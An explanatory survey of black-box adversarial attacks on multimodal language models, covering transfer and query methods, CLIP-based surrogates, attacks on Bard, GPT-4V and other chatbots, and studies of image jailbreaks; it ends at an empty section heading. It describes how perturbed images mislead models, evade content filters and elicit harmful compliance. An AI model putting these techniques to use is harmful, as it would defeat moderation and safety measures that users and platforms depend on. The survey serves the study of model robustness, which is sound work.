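# Black-Box Attacks on Multimodal Language Models and Their Effect on Medical Imaging, Accessibility and Content Moderation

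## Background: fooling image models from outside, 2013 to 2022

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are MLLMs, so a user can send them a photograph and ask what it shows. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that a model classifies or describes it wrongly. In a black-box attack, the attacker makes such an image with access only to the target model's inputs and outputs, not to its weights (the numbers set by training) or its gradients (which measure how fast the output changes with each input value).

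Researchers developed the two basic kinds of black-box attack between 2013 and 2022 on image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an altered image on an openly available model, the surrogate, and then submits that image unchanged to the closed target. In a query attack, the attacker sends many images to the target itself and uses each answer to choose the next image. Later attacks on multimodal language models build on both. A wrong description from an attacked model does little harm when the user is looking at the picture, but a good deal more when a blind person, a moderation filter or a software agent has no other information about it.

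### From pixels to text

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue that usually run from 0 to 255. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes 150,528 numbers. A neural network called the vision encoder turns them into a list of vectors, or embeddings. A projection then converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens, which are pieces of text. The language model receives these image tokens and the tokens of the user's question as one sequence. It produces its answer one token at a time, and at each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes this arrangement in PaliGemma 2, an open model in which the SigLIP encoder feeds the Gemma 2 language model.

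Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the same chain as three functions, where X is the input, Z its representation and Y the answer:

Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ) (encoding), Z_joint = f(Z₁, …, Zₙ) (fusion), Y = g(Z_joint) (output)

An error at the encoding stage passes through the other two stages because the language model in this design never receives the pixels. If the vectors for a photograph of a dog come to resemble those for a street market, the text will tend to describe a market. Developers often reuse encoders that others have trained on large image collections, and Jain and colleagues point out that the MLLM inherits the encoder's weaknesses. A decade of work on classifiers is therefore relevant to chatbots.

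Hallucination is text that describes objects, attributes or relations that are not in the image. MLLMs also hallucinate on ordinary images, but attackers design adversarial images to cause the error. Visual prompt injection is a different attack, in which the attacker puts text in the image and the model treats it as an instruction or as fact.

### What the attacker controls and what comes back

Outside attackers differ in how much they learn from the target model. Many chatbots return only text. Some services also return a probability for each label or token, which helps an attacker a great deal because it changes with every small alteration to the image and shows whether the alteration helped. A label changes only when the image crosses a boundary between two answers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed that attackers see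 only labels, arguing that real attackers have labels more often than probabilities. They discarded the probabilities that Amazon's service returned. Other attackers may only be able to place an image where a model will process it, such as on a web page, without seeing the model's answer.

It also matters who submits the image. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden photograph past a moderation filter can upload it directly, see whether it passed and try again. If the attacker instead plants an altered picture on a website, a stranger has to submit it in good faith. The attacker does not know what the stranger will ask or whether the browser or app has resized or compressed the file, and normally never sees the reply. The attacker can test the picture beforehand through their own account on the same service, but can only guess at the conditions under which the stranger will submit it.

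An attacker may also control only part of the image that the model receives. NVIDIA gives the example of an agent that operates a computer by reading screenshots. An attacker who can only buy a banner advertisement optimises just the pixels of that banner. NVIDIA found that such patches fail unless their placement is almost exact. To make them more robust, attackers have to optimise them under random shifts, rotations and changes of brightness.

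The conventional measure of an alteration's size is the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. With ε = 16/255, each value on the scale from 0 to 255 may move by at most 16 in either direction. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136, and a value of 250 can rise only to 255, the top of the scale. In symbols, the condition is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation (the list of all changes). All 150,528 numbers may change by the full amount at the same time. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, use 16/255 as their standard budget against commercial MLLMs.

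An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer; a targeted attack aims at one chosen false answer. Both are optimisation problems over δ within the budget. Let F be the model and L a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from a given answer:

untargeted: maximise L(F(x + δ), y_true)

targeted: minimise L(F(x + δ), y_target)

An untargeted attack makes a classifier label a pug as anything other than a pug, while a targeted attack makes it give a specific wrong label, such as "sea lion". The experiments below show how much harder targeted attacks are than untargeted ones when the attacker has no access to the model's internals.

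### Why small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) presented the first adversarial images for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a standard numerical optimiser to approximate the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a chosen label. They altered pictures of different things so that AlexNet, the best-known image network of the time, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness levels. They found an adversarial version of every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise had no comparable effect. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, they added noise so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Far weaker adversarial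 changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that such images lie in rare "pockets" that ordinary test data almost never hit. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simpler account, which needs no deep network at all. Take a linear model, whose output is the weighted sum w·x of its inputs. Shift every input by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If there are n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, the output grows by

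ε · m · n

The limit on each pixel's change stays the same however large the image is, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels. Suppose a linear model has 150,528 inputs scaled from 0 to 1 and a mean absolute weight of 0.01. Shifting each input by 16/255, about 0.063, in the worst direction moves the output by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.063, or about 94, though each input contributes about 0.0006 on average. In logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, an increase of only 5 in the output multiplies the odds of the answer by about 150.

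The same arithmetic explains why random noise is much less harmful. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 16/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.24, nearly 400 times less than in the worst direction. An attacker with the gradient in effect knows the weights and can choose that worst direction, whereas noise from a camera sensor does not depend on the weights.

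Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them out of nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train. On that reasoning one step along the sign of the gradient should be enough:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss that training minimised, θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. This technique is called the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, which is deeper, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. An ε of 0.25 is large, about 64 of the 255 levels, but people can still read the digits easily because each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink. Photographs needed much smaller changes. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces what became the standard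 illustration, a panda that a network labelled a gibbon after a change invisible to the eye.

A single step relies on the gradient staying the same over the whole distance, which in a deep network it does not. Several small steps, with a new gradient at each, do better, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports of an early iterative version. The general form is projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers usually trace to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a work on training sturdier classifiers. For a targeted attack one step reads:

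δₜ₊₁ = Π[ δₜ − α · sign(∇_δ L(F(x + δₜ), y_target)) ]

The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then changes every pixel's value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection Π then limits each pixel's total change to ε and keeps its value valid. An untargeted attack replaces the target with the true answer and the minus sign with a plus, so that each step raises the loss.

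The same procedure works on an MLLM with little change. NVIDIA gave PaliGemma 2 a picture of a red traffic light with the fixed question of whether to stop or go, and used the difference between the two words' logits as the loss. After four steps, "stop" still led "go" by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty, by 13.7 to 5.6. The same loop also made the model answer "eject", which the designer of a driving system would probably not have anticipated. NVIDIA had the model's weights and could compute the exact gradient, but an outsider has to get a gradient some other way or work without one.

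### Transfer: computing the attack on another model

Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that an image made to fool one network often misleads another. To measure this, they split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves, trained three networks on one half or the other, and computed adversarial digits against each. With the distortion enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, these digits caused error rates of 96% and 98% in a differently built network trained on the same half, and 22% to 50% in networks trained on the other half. Random noise of the same strength caused fewer than 3% errors. Without the enlargement, error rates across the two halves were only 5% to 8%. Even in these early experiments, an image needed a larger change to fool an unknown model than a known one.

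Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the similar weights that networks learn when trained on the same task. In their account, a perturbation made for one network needs to align only partly with a second network's gradient to cause errors there. As evidence, they reported that when a deep maxout network and a simple softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. They acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all the errors.

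If similarly trained networks fail in similar ways, an attacker can try to train a copy of the target. Papernot and colleagues did this against services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The attacker sends images to the target, records the labels, and trains a substitute network on these pairs. The attacker then uses the fast gradient sign method to compute adversarial images on the substitute and sends those to the target. The training images have to be chosen carefully, because nobody can send every possible image and a substitute trained on random noise learned nothing useful. Papernot and colleagues began with a small set of digits and in each round added versions of the images shifted in the direction that changed the substitute's output fastest, to locate the boundaries between labels.

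In one version, they drew the first hundred digits by hand on a laptop trackpad and expanded them to 6,400 images over six rounds. The resulting substitute classified only 67% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the MetaMind model. Yet 78.7% of the adversarial digits computed on it misled the MetaMind model, and the rate rose to 84.2% when the starting set came from MNIST itself. Against Amazon and Google, with 800 queries and an even simpler substitute, the rates were 96.2% and 88.9%. Evidently, a substitute need not be accurate as long as its decision boundaries roughly match the target's.

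These percentages overstate what an outsider could have done to a commercial product in 2016. Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers that they had trained themselves through the three services. Amazon's was a form of logistic regression, the kind of model to which the linear argument applies most strongly. The attacks could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels, nearly five times the 16 that later work on photographs allows. They were also untargeted, and as the limit increased, most of the altered digits were classified as 4s and 8s.

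One of their side results has lasted better. They trained a digit classifier of their own on adversarial examples with a small budget, a common defence, and then attacked it at ε = 0.3. An attack computed directly on the defended model succeeded in 10% of cases; one computed on an undefended substitute succeeded in 39%. The defence had flattened the model's gradients without moving its boundaries far enough, and the substitute supplied the missing gradient. (Training with the larger budget of 0.3 did stop this attack, at 1.3%.)

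Substitute training does not scale well. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), only a handful of companies could train a network to mimic GPT-3. But attackers did not need to train their own substitutes, because by 2016 anyone could download strong networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) computed adversarial versions of 100 photographs on one of five such networks, without querying the other four, and then tested the images on those four.

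Untargeted attacks transferred readily. The other networks still labelled between 5% and 39% of the altered photographs correctly, depending on the pair. Targeted attacks almost never did: between 0% and 4% of the images received the chosen label on a second network, and larger distortions did not help. Liu and colleagues then computed the perturbation on four networks at once and kept the fifth for the test. With Jₖ for the probabilities that network k assigns, αₖ for its share in the ensemble and d for the distance between the two images, the altered image x* minimises

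−log( Σₖ αₖ · Jₖ(x*)[y_target] ) + λ · d(x, x*)

A perturbation that works on several models at once should be less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. The held-out network now assigned the chosen label to 11% to 46% of the images. In untargeted attacks, its accuracy fell to 6% or less.

They also submitted their images to Clarifai, a company that sold image tagging, without knowing its model, training data or list of labels. Of the targeted images made with the ensemble, 76% received tags unrelated to the original picture, and 18% received tags close to the target, as judged by eye. For images made with a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%. The distortion was also large by later standards. The targeted ensemble images had a root-mean-square difference from the originals of about 30 levels per pixel value, whereas a budget of 16/255 limits that difference to 16. Even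 so, this was the first demonstration that an attacker could steer an unknown commercial image model towards a chosen answer, and most later work followed the same pattern.

Liu and colleagues also tested the explanation from shared weights, and it failed on these larger networks. The gradients of different ImageNet models were almost at right angles to each other. However, the boundaries around the correct label lined up: moving away from the original photograph, the networks stopped classifying it correctly at similar distances. This accounts fairly well for untargeted transfer. Targeted transfer is hard because the networks assign different labels beyond the boundary. In the planes that Liu and colleagues mapped around one photograph, each network produced at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so a single step in one direction was unlikely to reach a particular label.

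Later work improved the optimisation method. Plain iterative attacks can transfer worse than expected because they overfit to the surrogate model. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) added a running sum of past gradients, so that each step follows the accumulated direction instead of the latest gradient alone. It found that successive steps were better aligned with each other, and it links this to transfer because a steadier attack reacts less to local irregularities and is less likely to end at a solution that works only on the surrogate. It also offers a simpler explanation, that aligned steps produce a larger total perturbation within the same per-pixel limit.

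Random image transformations serve the same purpose. At every step, the attacker slightly resizes or shifts the image before computing the gradient, a technique that *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022) calls diverse inputs. Perturbations that depend on the exact alignment of pixels with one network's filters fail under these changes, and those that remain are more likely to fool a network with different filters. The technique also helps an attacker who plants an image on a website, because the file may well be resized before it reaches the model. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) combined an ensemble of four ordinary networks with diverse inputs and another technique for withstanding small shifts. The resulting images fooled eight defended classifiers in 82% of cases on average, although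 they were computed without reference to any of the defences.

### Queries: estimating the gradient from answers

An attacker who receives scores can measure the slope for one input value by raising it slightly, sending the image, and dividing the change in the score by the size of the step. Measuring the full gradient for a 224×224 colour image this way takes 150,528 queries, plus one for the unaltered image. That is enough for a single step of PGD, so ten steps need about one and a half million queries. Paid services charge for queries, and Papernot and colleagues had already noted that heavy querying is easy to detect, though an attacker can split the queries among several accounts.

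In 2017, Chen and colleagues published ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which kept this principle but needed fewer measurements. It measures slopes for only a small random selection of values at each step, and it can search for the perturbation at a lower resolution, where there are fewer values to measure.

Random directions reduce the number further. Instead of changing one value at a time, the attacker draws a random pattern u that covers the whole image, sends one copy with a little of the pattern added and another with the same amount subtracted, and compares the two scores. If adding the pattern raised the score, the gradient has a component along u, and the difference gives its size. With m patterns and a small step σ, the estimate is

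g ≈ (1/m) · Σᵢ uᵢ · [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ] / 2σ

With fifty patterns, this takes a hundred queries, against 150,000 for the value-by-value method. The estimate is rough because fifty directions cover very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions, so the attacker has to take more steps. But it points the right way on average, which is enough for an attack. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) used this estimator, which comes from a method called natural evolution strategies (NES), to attack Google Cloud Vision. That was a harder target than the Google service in the substitute experiments, because Google had trained the model on its own large data set and the attackers knew nothing about the architecture or the training data.

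Square Attack, published by Andriushchenko and colleagues in 2020, uses no gradients at all. It changes the colour of a randomly placed square within the allowed perturbation, queries the model for a score, and keeps the change only if the score has moved in the right direction. All three methods need scores, but Boundary Attack, published by Brendel and colleagues in 2017, needs only labels. It starts from an image that already has the false label the attacker wants and moves it towards the original photograph in small random steps, rejecting any step that loses that label. The final image looks much like the original but still has the false label. The attack is slow because each query reveals only which side of the boundary an image is on.

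Neither scheme applies directly to a chatbot that answers in sentences, because it returns no label and often no score. The attacker first has to turn the text into a number, for instance by comparing it with the description the attack is meant to produce. An attacker who plants an image for others to submit gets no feedback when they do. Nie and colleagues consider transfer attacks the more practical and scalable threat because they need little feedback.

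### CLIP, and how to score an attack on free text

What transfer attacks lacked around 2020 was a surrogate that resembled a general-purpose vision system. An ImageNet classifier knows 1,000 categories, and an attack on it can aim at nothing else. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on pictures with their captions so that a picture and its own caption receive similar vectors and mismatched pairs receive dissimilar ones. The weights were open for anyone to download. (CLIP also responds to words written inside a picture, which opened a separate line of attack.)

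For the attacker this changed the loss and left the rest of the machinery alone. With f for the image encoder, the task becomes

maximise cos( f(x + δ), f(x_target) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where the cosine measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. The target can be any photograph, or through the text encoder any sentence. PGD, momentum, random transformations and ensembles all apply as before, with several CLIP versions in place of several classifiers.

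Whether the result transfers depends on how closely CLIP's encoders resemble those inside later models. The open MLLM LLaVA contains a CLIP encoder, and PaliGemma 2 uses SigLIP, which was trained on images and captions in much the same way as CLIP. Nie and colleagues measured the resemblance on 1,000 captioned photographs using centred kernel alignment, which is high when two networks place the same pictures in a similar pattern of near and far, even if the vectors themselves differ. They compared two CLIP encoders with the encoders of two open MLLMs, LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL 3.5, and found substantial similarity in the last few layers, in some cases higher just before the final layer than at it. Nobody outside the companies can run this comparison on closed commercial models, so the evidence that their encoders resemble CLIP's is indirect and comes from the success of attacks computed on CLIP.

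Free-text answers also make successes harder to count. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images that meet the criterion for success. With a classifier, researchers can calculate it by comparing labels. An MLLM may answer "a busy street market" or "people shopping at outdoor stalls", and both would be successes for an attacker who aimed at a market scene. Researchers therefore use a second language model to make the comparison. In Nie and colleagues' procedure, the target model describes the adversarial image and, separately, the target image. The second model, the judge, receives both descriptions with fixed instructions and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as a success.

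If the judge scores a model's descriptions of five attacked images at 0.2, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9, the ASR is 60% with a threshold of 0.5, 80% with 0.4 and 40% with 0.6. Researchers disagree about where to set the threshold. Nie and colleagues also report the average score (0.56 here), which does not depend on a threshold but still depends on the judge and its instructions. They use different criteria for other tasks. In content moderation, an attack succeeds when the model calls an unsafe image safe, whatever else it writes about the image, and in question answering they measure how far accuracy falls.

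## The first attacks on commercial vision-language chatbots, 2023 to 2024

Researchers first tried these methods on multimodal language models in the spring of 2023. OpenAI had presented GPT-4, the most interesting target, as a model that could read images, but was withholding that feature from the public over safety concerns. The first study therefore used open models as substitutes, and tests on commercial chatbots followed in the autumn. Companies have since replaced every commercial model attacked in 2023 and 2024, and attacks from 2025 onwards succeed far more often. The success rates below are out of date, but later attacks still use the same objectives.

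### AttackVLM: matching a caption or a picture

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, designed a targeted attack now known as AttackVLM. The attacker chooses a sentence for the model to give as its answer and may change each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 levels, half the limit used in most later work. The attacker does not control the user's question.

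The obvious way to do this with CLIP is to move the image's vector towards the vector of the chosen caption. With f for the image encoder, g for the text encoder and c for the caption, the attacker solves

maximise f(x + δ) · g(c)

The alternative takes a detour through a second picture. The attacker gives the caption to an image generator h, such as Stable Diffusion, and matches the photograph to the picture that comes out:

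maximise f(x + δ) · f(h(c))

Zhao and colleagues solved both with projected gradient descent, using CLIP and a similar open model, BLIP, as surrogates. One image took less than a second on a single data-centre GPU.

Matching the photograph to a generated picture of the caption worked better than matching it to the caption itself, and the scores on the surrogate models suggest why. In one CLIP model, unaltered photographs had a similarity of 0.14 to the chosen captions, and generated pictures of the captioned scenes had 0.31. Matching to the picture raised the attacked photographs to 0.30, about the same as the generated pictures, while matching to the caption raised them to 0.57, well above what a fitting picture would normally score. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting. An image can hardly reach 0.57 by looking like the scene, so the perturbation must exploit peculiarities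 in how this one model aligns pictures with text, which other models need not share. Matching to a picture limits this, because the attack has nothing left to gain once the two image vectors coincide. Zhao and colleagues also cited evidence that models of this type treat a caption much like an unordered bag of words, which makes its vector a poor guide to a whole scene.

A second stage improved the image by querying the target. The target returned only text, so Zhao and colleagues turned each answer into a number by encoding it and measuring its similarity to the chosen caption:

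s(x) = g(answer to x) · g(c)

They then estimated the gradient of s from random directions, as earlier query attacks on classifiers had done. At 100 queries per step for eight steps, one image takes about 800 queries. The starting image matters because a query is wasted if a small change to the picture leaves the answer, and therefore the score, exactly the same. An image from the transfer stage often already produces partly wrong answers, so small changes are more likely to affect the score. When Zhao and colleagues divided a fixed budget between the two stages, a mixture did better than either stage alone.

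They attacked six open models, using ImageNet photographs and captions drawn at random from another collection. The table gives the average similarity between the model's answer and the chosen caption, measured with several CLIP text encoders.

| Target model (parameters) | Unaltered photograph | Matched to caption | Matched to picture | Matched to picture, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (224 million) | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
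| UniDiffuser (1.4 billion) | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt (1.7 billion) | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 (3.7 billion) | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA (13.3 billion) | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 (14.1 billion) | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

These are similarity scores, not success rates, and they start at around 0.4 because CLIP finds some similarity between almost any two captions. On LLaVA and Img2Prompt, the transfer stage raised the score by only 0.012 and 0.015, and the queries produced nearly all of the gain. BLIP's high score is weak evidence of transfer because BLIP was also a surrogate. The published caption-matching rows for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical under every encoder, so one of them may be a copying error. Still, 800 text answers were enough to move all six models towards a chosen false caption.

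In one example, BLIP-2 described a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car, close to the attack's target of a hand-drawn Porsche. MiniGPT-4 kept describing the false scene when the user asked follow-up questions, as expected of a model that uses the same corrupted image vectors throughout the conversation.

AttackVLM's transfer stage largely failed against the next generation of models. When another group ran it against small commercial models from Google and OpenAI in 2024, it succeeded on between 0% and 2% of images.

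### Bard, Bing Chat, GPT-4V and ERNIE Bot

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first measurements on commercial chatbots in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* They tested Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, in September 2023, soon after Google had given it image input. They used 100 photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard misidentified the main object, not if it invented details or got colours, counts or backgrounds wrong.

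Their first objective, the image embedding attack, has no target. It pushes the photograph's vectors away from their original position in several surrogate encoders fᵢ at once:

maximise Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x)‖²

The surrogates were an ordinary image classifier and the encoders of CLIP and BLIP-2. The second objective, the text description attack, runs through complete surrogate MLLMs (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4). It raises the probability that they produce a particular false sentence y, token by token, in reply to the prompt p:

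maximise Σᵢ Σₜ log pᵢ(yₜ | x + δ, p, y₍<t₎)

Dong and colleagues needed a target sentence because a photograph has many correct descriptions, and if an attack only makes one of them less likely, the model can still give another. For both objectives, they used two techniques that improve transfer. One varies the image's frequency content during optimisation, and the other searches for perturbations that work against all the surrogates and still work after small changes.

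The image embedding attack fooled Bard on 22 of the 100 photographs, and Bard refused to process another 5. The text description attack fooled it on 10. Without any attack, Bard made no such errors. Dong and colleagues suggested that the image embedding attack did better because vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do, and because the language models in commercial products were much larger than those in their surrogates. The comparison is not quite fair to the text description attack, which had to aim for one particular sentence, while the image embedding attack could change the image in any way that led away from a correct description. But their explanation fits later results well.

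A smaller test supported the use of several surrogate encoders. On 20 of the photographs, attacks computed on a single encoder fooled Bard at most once, attacks on two encoders two or three times, and the attack on all three four times. These counts are very small, but they agree with what earlier work on classifiers had found about ensembles. Successful images still misled Bard when the user reworded the request for a description, which matters because an attacker cannot know what a user will ask.

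Dong and colleagues then submitted the same 100 images to three other products. GPT-4V, OpenAI's version of GPT-4 with image input, failed on 45%, Microsoft's Bing Chat on 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot on 86%. They concluded that Bard was the most robust of the four. With only 100 images, the failure rates for Bard and Bing Chat are each uncertain by eight or nine points either way, so the data don't show which of the two failed less often. They differed more in their refusals. Bing Chat refused 30% of the images because it detected noise in them, leaving 44 that it described correctly, compared with 73 for Bard. GPT-4V refused none, and Dong and colleagues attributed its higher failure rate partly to vague descriptions of the altered images. The 45% therefore combines vague descriptions with confident false ones, which are different problems for someone relying on the answer.

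Dong and colleagues also used similar perturbations to get some images past Bard's filters for faces and for violent or sexual content.

The attacker in these experiments could not choose which mistake the chatbot would make. Bard misidentified a panda's face as a woman's and a stone castle as two men, and ERNIE Bot misidentified a cup of coffee as a watch. Attacks from 2025 onward are much more effective, even against far stronger models, and let the attacker choose what the model mistakes the image for.

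### AnyAttack and Chain of Attack

AttackVLM has to run a new optimisation for every pair of photograph and target. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained a network to produce the perturbation directly. The network receives the CLIP vector of a target picture x and outputs a pattern of noise δ. Training adds this noise to an unrelated picture xᵣ and adjusts the network until the encoder f treats the sum like the target:

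minimise L( f(xᵣ + δ), f(x) )

Training requires no labels because each picture serves as its own target, so Zhang and colleagues could use LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. The loss also pushes each altered picture away from the other targets in the same batch, so the noise must encode what distinguishes its own target. After training, the network needs only a single pass to turn any photograph into an attack aimed at any other picture.

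Zhang and colleagues tested 100 targets on two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They gave each model an altered image and a text that fitted the target, and asked whether the text was highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant to the image. Counting either of the first two answers as a success, they reported rates of 31% for Gemini and 38% for GPT-4o mini. This criterion is generous, because answering "partially relevant" falls far short of describing the target unprompted. Still, the two models did not give that answer readily, since AttackVLM's images received it in at most 2% of cases. For Claude and Microsoft Copilot, Zhang and colleagues showed individual examples without a success rate. Their abstract describes a "systemic vulnerability", but a success rate of about a third on two small models does not support so broad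 a claim.

A good part of AnyAttack's gain may also have come from using an ensemble of surrogate encoders, a technique already known to help, rather than from its trained generator. The best version of AnyAttack used two additional surrogate encoders during its final training, whereas AttackVLM had only one encoder in total. On an open benchmark that pairs images with statements, AnyAttack scored 44.8% with the extra encoders and 17.5% without them. An attack adapted from image classification scored 24.8%.

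*Chain of Attack* (2024) still optimised a perturbation for each image, but updated it through a chain of intermediate steps, each guided by the image's current meaning as text as well as its visual vector. It targeted the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and three smaller captioning models. The larger models were harder to attack, and it was much easier to make them give an unrelated answer than the intended one. The conference version (2025) also argued that similarity scores of the kind Zhao and colleagues had used were not enough, and added a language model to judge whether attacks succeeded, as most later studies do.

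When researchers re-ran AnyAttack and Chain of Attack on the commercial models of 2026, the success rates of both had fallen close to zero.

### Jailbreak images that did not transfer

In July 2024 a much larger study seemed to contradict all of this. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for image jailbreaks, which are images that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They wanted a single image that worked with any harmful request and on models they had not optimised it for.

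They used more than 40 open models, 18 of which they had built themselves by combining six language models with three types of vision encoder. Because the models differed in known ways, the researchers could check whether a shared encoder, a shared language model or safety training made any difference to transfer. They optimised each image on pairs of harmful requests and helpful answers:

minimise −log Πₙ Πₘ pₘ( answerₙ | requestₙ, image )

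Here m indexes the attacked models and n indexes the pairs. The pixels could take any value, so the attacker had far more freedom than a budget of 16/255 allows. Schaeffer and colleagues scored the results by having Claude 3 Opus judge whether an answer was both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions.

Every image worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. None worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Optimising an image on eight models together, the standard remedy since 2016, succeeded against all eight about as quickly as against one, but the image still failed on every model outside the group.

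Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for the point at which transfer begins. They started with four models that had identical encoders, language models and initial connectors (the projection between encoder and language model), and trained three of them on additional data. An image made for the first model raised the rate of harmful answers in the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% in the first model. Further training also weakened the effect. When they attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tested the same model after three, the rate was about 40%, not far above the 30% it had without any attack. Attacking an ensemble of eight near-copies of the target did produce strong transfer, but an outsider would not have such copies of a commercial model.

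One variant resisted even images optimised against that ensemble. It started from the same components, but its developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues inferred that how visual information enters the language model is critical to transfer. They also suggested that an image offers so many possible solutions that the optimiser can easily find one that breaks eight particular models without finding anything that models have in common. A text jailbreak of 20 tokens has at most about 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms, while a 512 by 512 colour image has about 10 to the power of two million.

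Earlier work by Niu and colleagues had claimed the opposite, reporting jailbreak images that transferred between open models. They counted an attack as successful when the answer did not begin with a stock refusal. Schaeffer and colleagues took one of the published examples, gave LLaVA the same request without an image, and received an almost identical answer, so the image had apparently contributed nothing. A success rate for any attack on free-text models therefore means little without the corresponding rate for unaltered input.

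Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that transfer attacks on these models were impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more elaborate methods. The models they used also contained language models, such as Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, that are generations behind those of 2026.

### What the model sees and how it behaves

Their own literature review lists the Bard study and AttackVLM among the attacks that did transfer. The two sets of results are compatible because the attacks require different behavior from the target.

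An attacker only has to change the encoder's output vectors to get a false description. Encoders trained on captioned pictures represent street markets in fairly similar ways, so a perturbation that moves a photograph towards "market" in several open encoders may do the same in a closed one. The target's language model then works normally, and nothing triggers a refusal because describing a market is harmless.

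A jailbreak image has to change how the language model responds to a request it has already understood correctly. No ordinary photograph means "comply with harmful requests", so encoders have no shared representation of that idea for an attacker to target. The optimiser must instead find vectors that happen to push one particular language model, through one particular connector, into unusual behaviour. Another model, or the same one after more training, responds differently to those vectors. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction between jailbreaks that exploit the interaction of image and text and attacks on the encoder that aim at a fixed answer.

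The Bard experiments suggest the same. The attack on encoders alone succeeded about twice as often as the attack through whole surrogate models, which also depends on those models' connectors and language models. But nobody in this period tested this directly by optimising for false descriptions and for jailbreaks on the same models with the same method. Part of the difference may come from the optimisation, because Dong and colleagues used techniques designed for transfer, while Schaeffer and colleagues mostly did not, apart from their ensembles. A shared type of encoder also did not guarantee that false descriptions would transfer. AttackVLM's transfer stage hardly affected LLaVA, even though LLaVA contains a CLIP encoder.

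The evidence published by the end of 2024 suggested a real but limited threat. An outsider could make a commercial chatbot misdescribe a photograph fairly often, but could seldom choose the false description. Larger models seemed more resistant, although the comparison in *Chain of Attack* included no model above 13 billion parameters, and its larger models also differed from the smaller ones in design. Schaeffer and colleagues thought it possible that vision-language models were inherently harder to attack by transfer than image classifiers or text-only models. None of these studies had measured a targeted attack on a company's leading model by a strict criterion, so there was little evidence for the belief that chosen false descriptions would remain rare there, and attacks published in 2025 disproved it.

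## Images made to increase hallucination, January 2025

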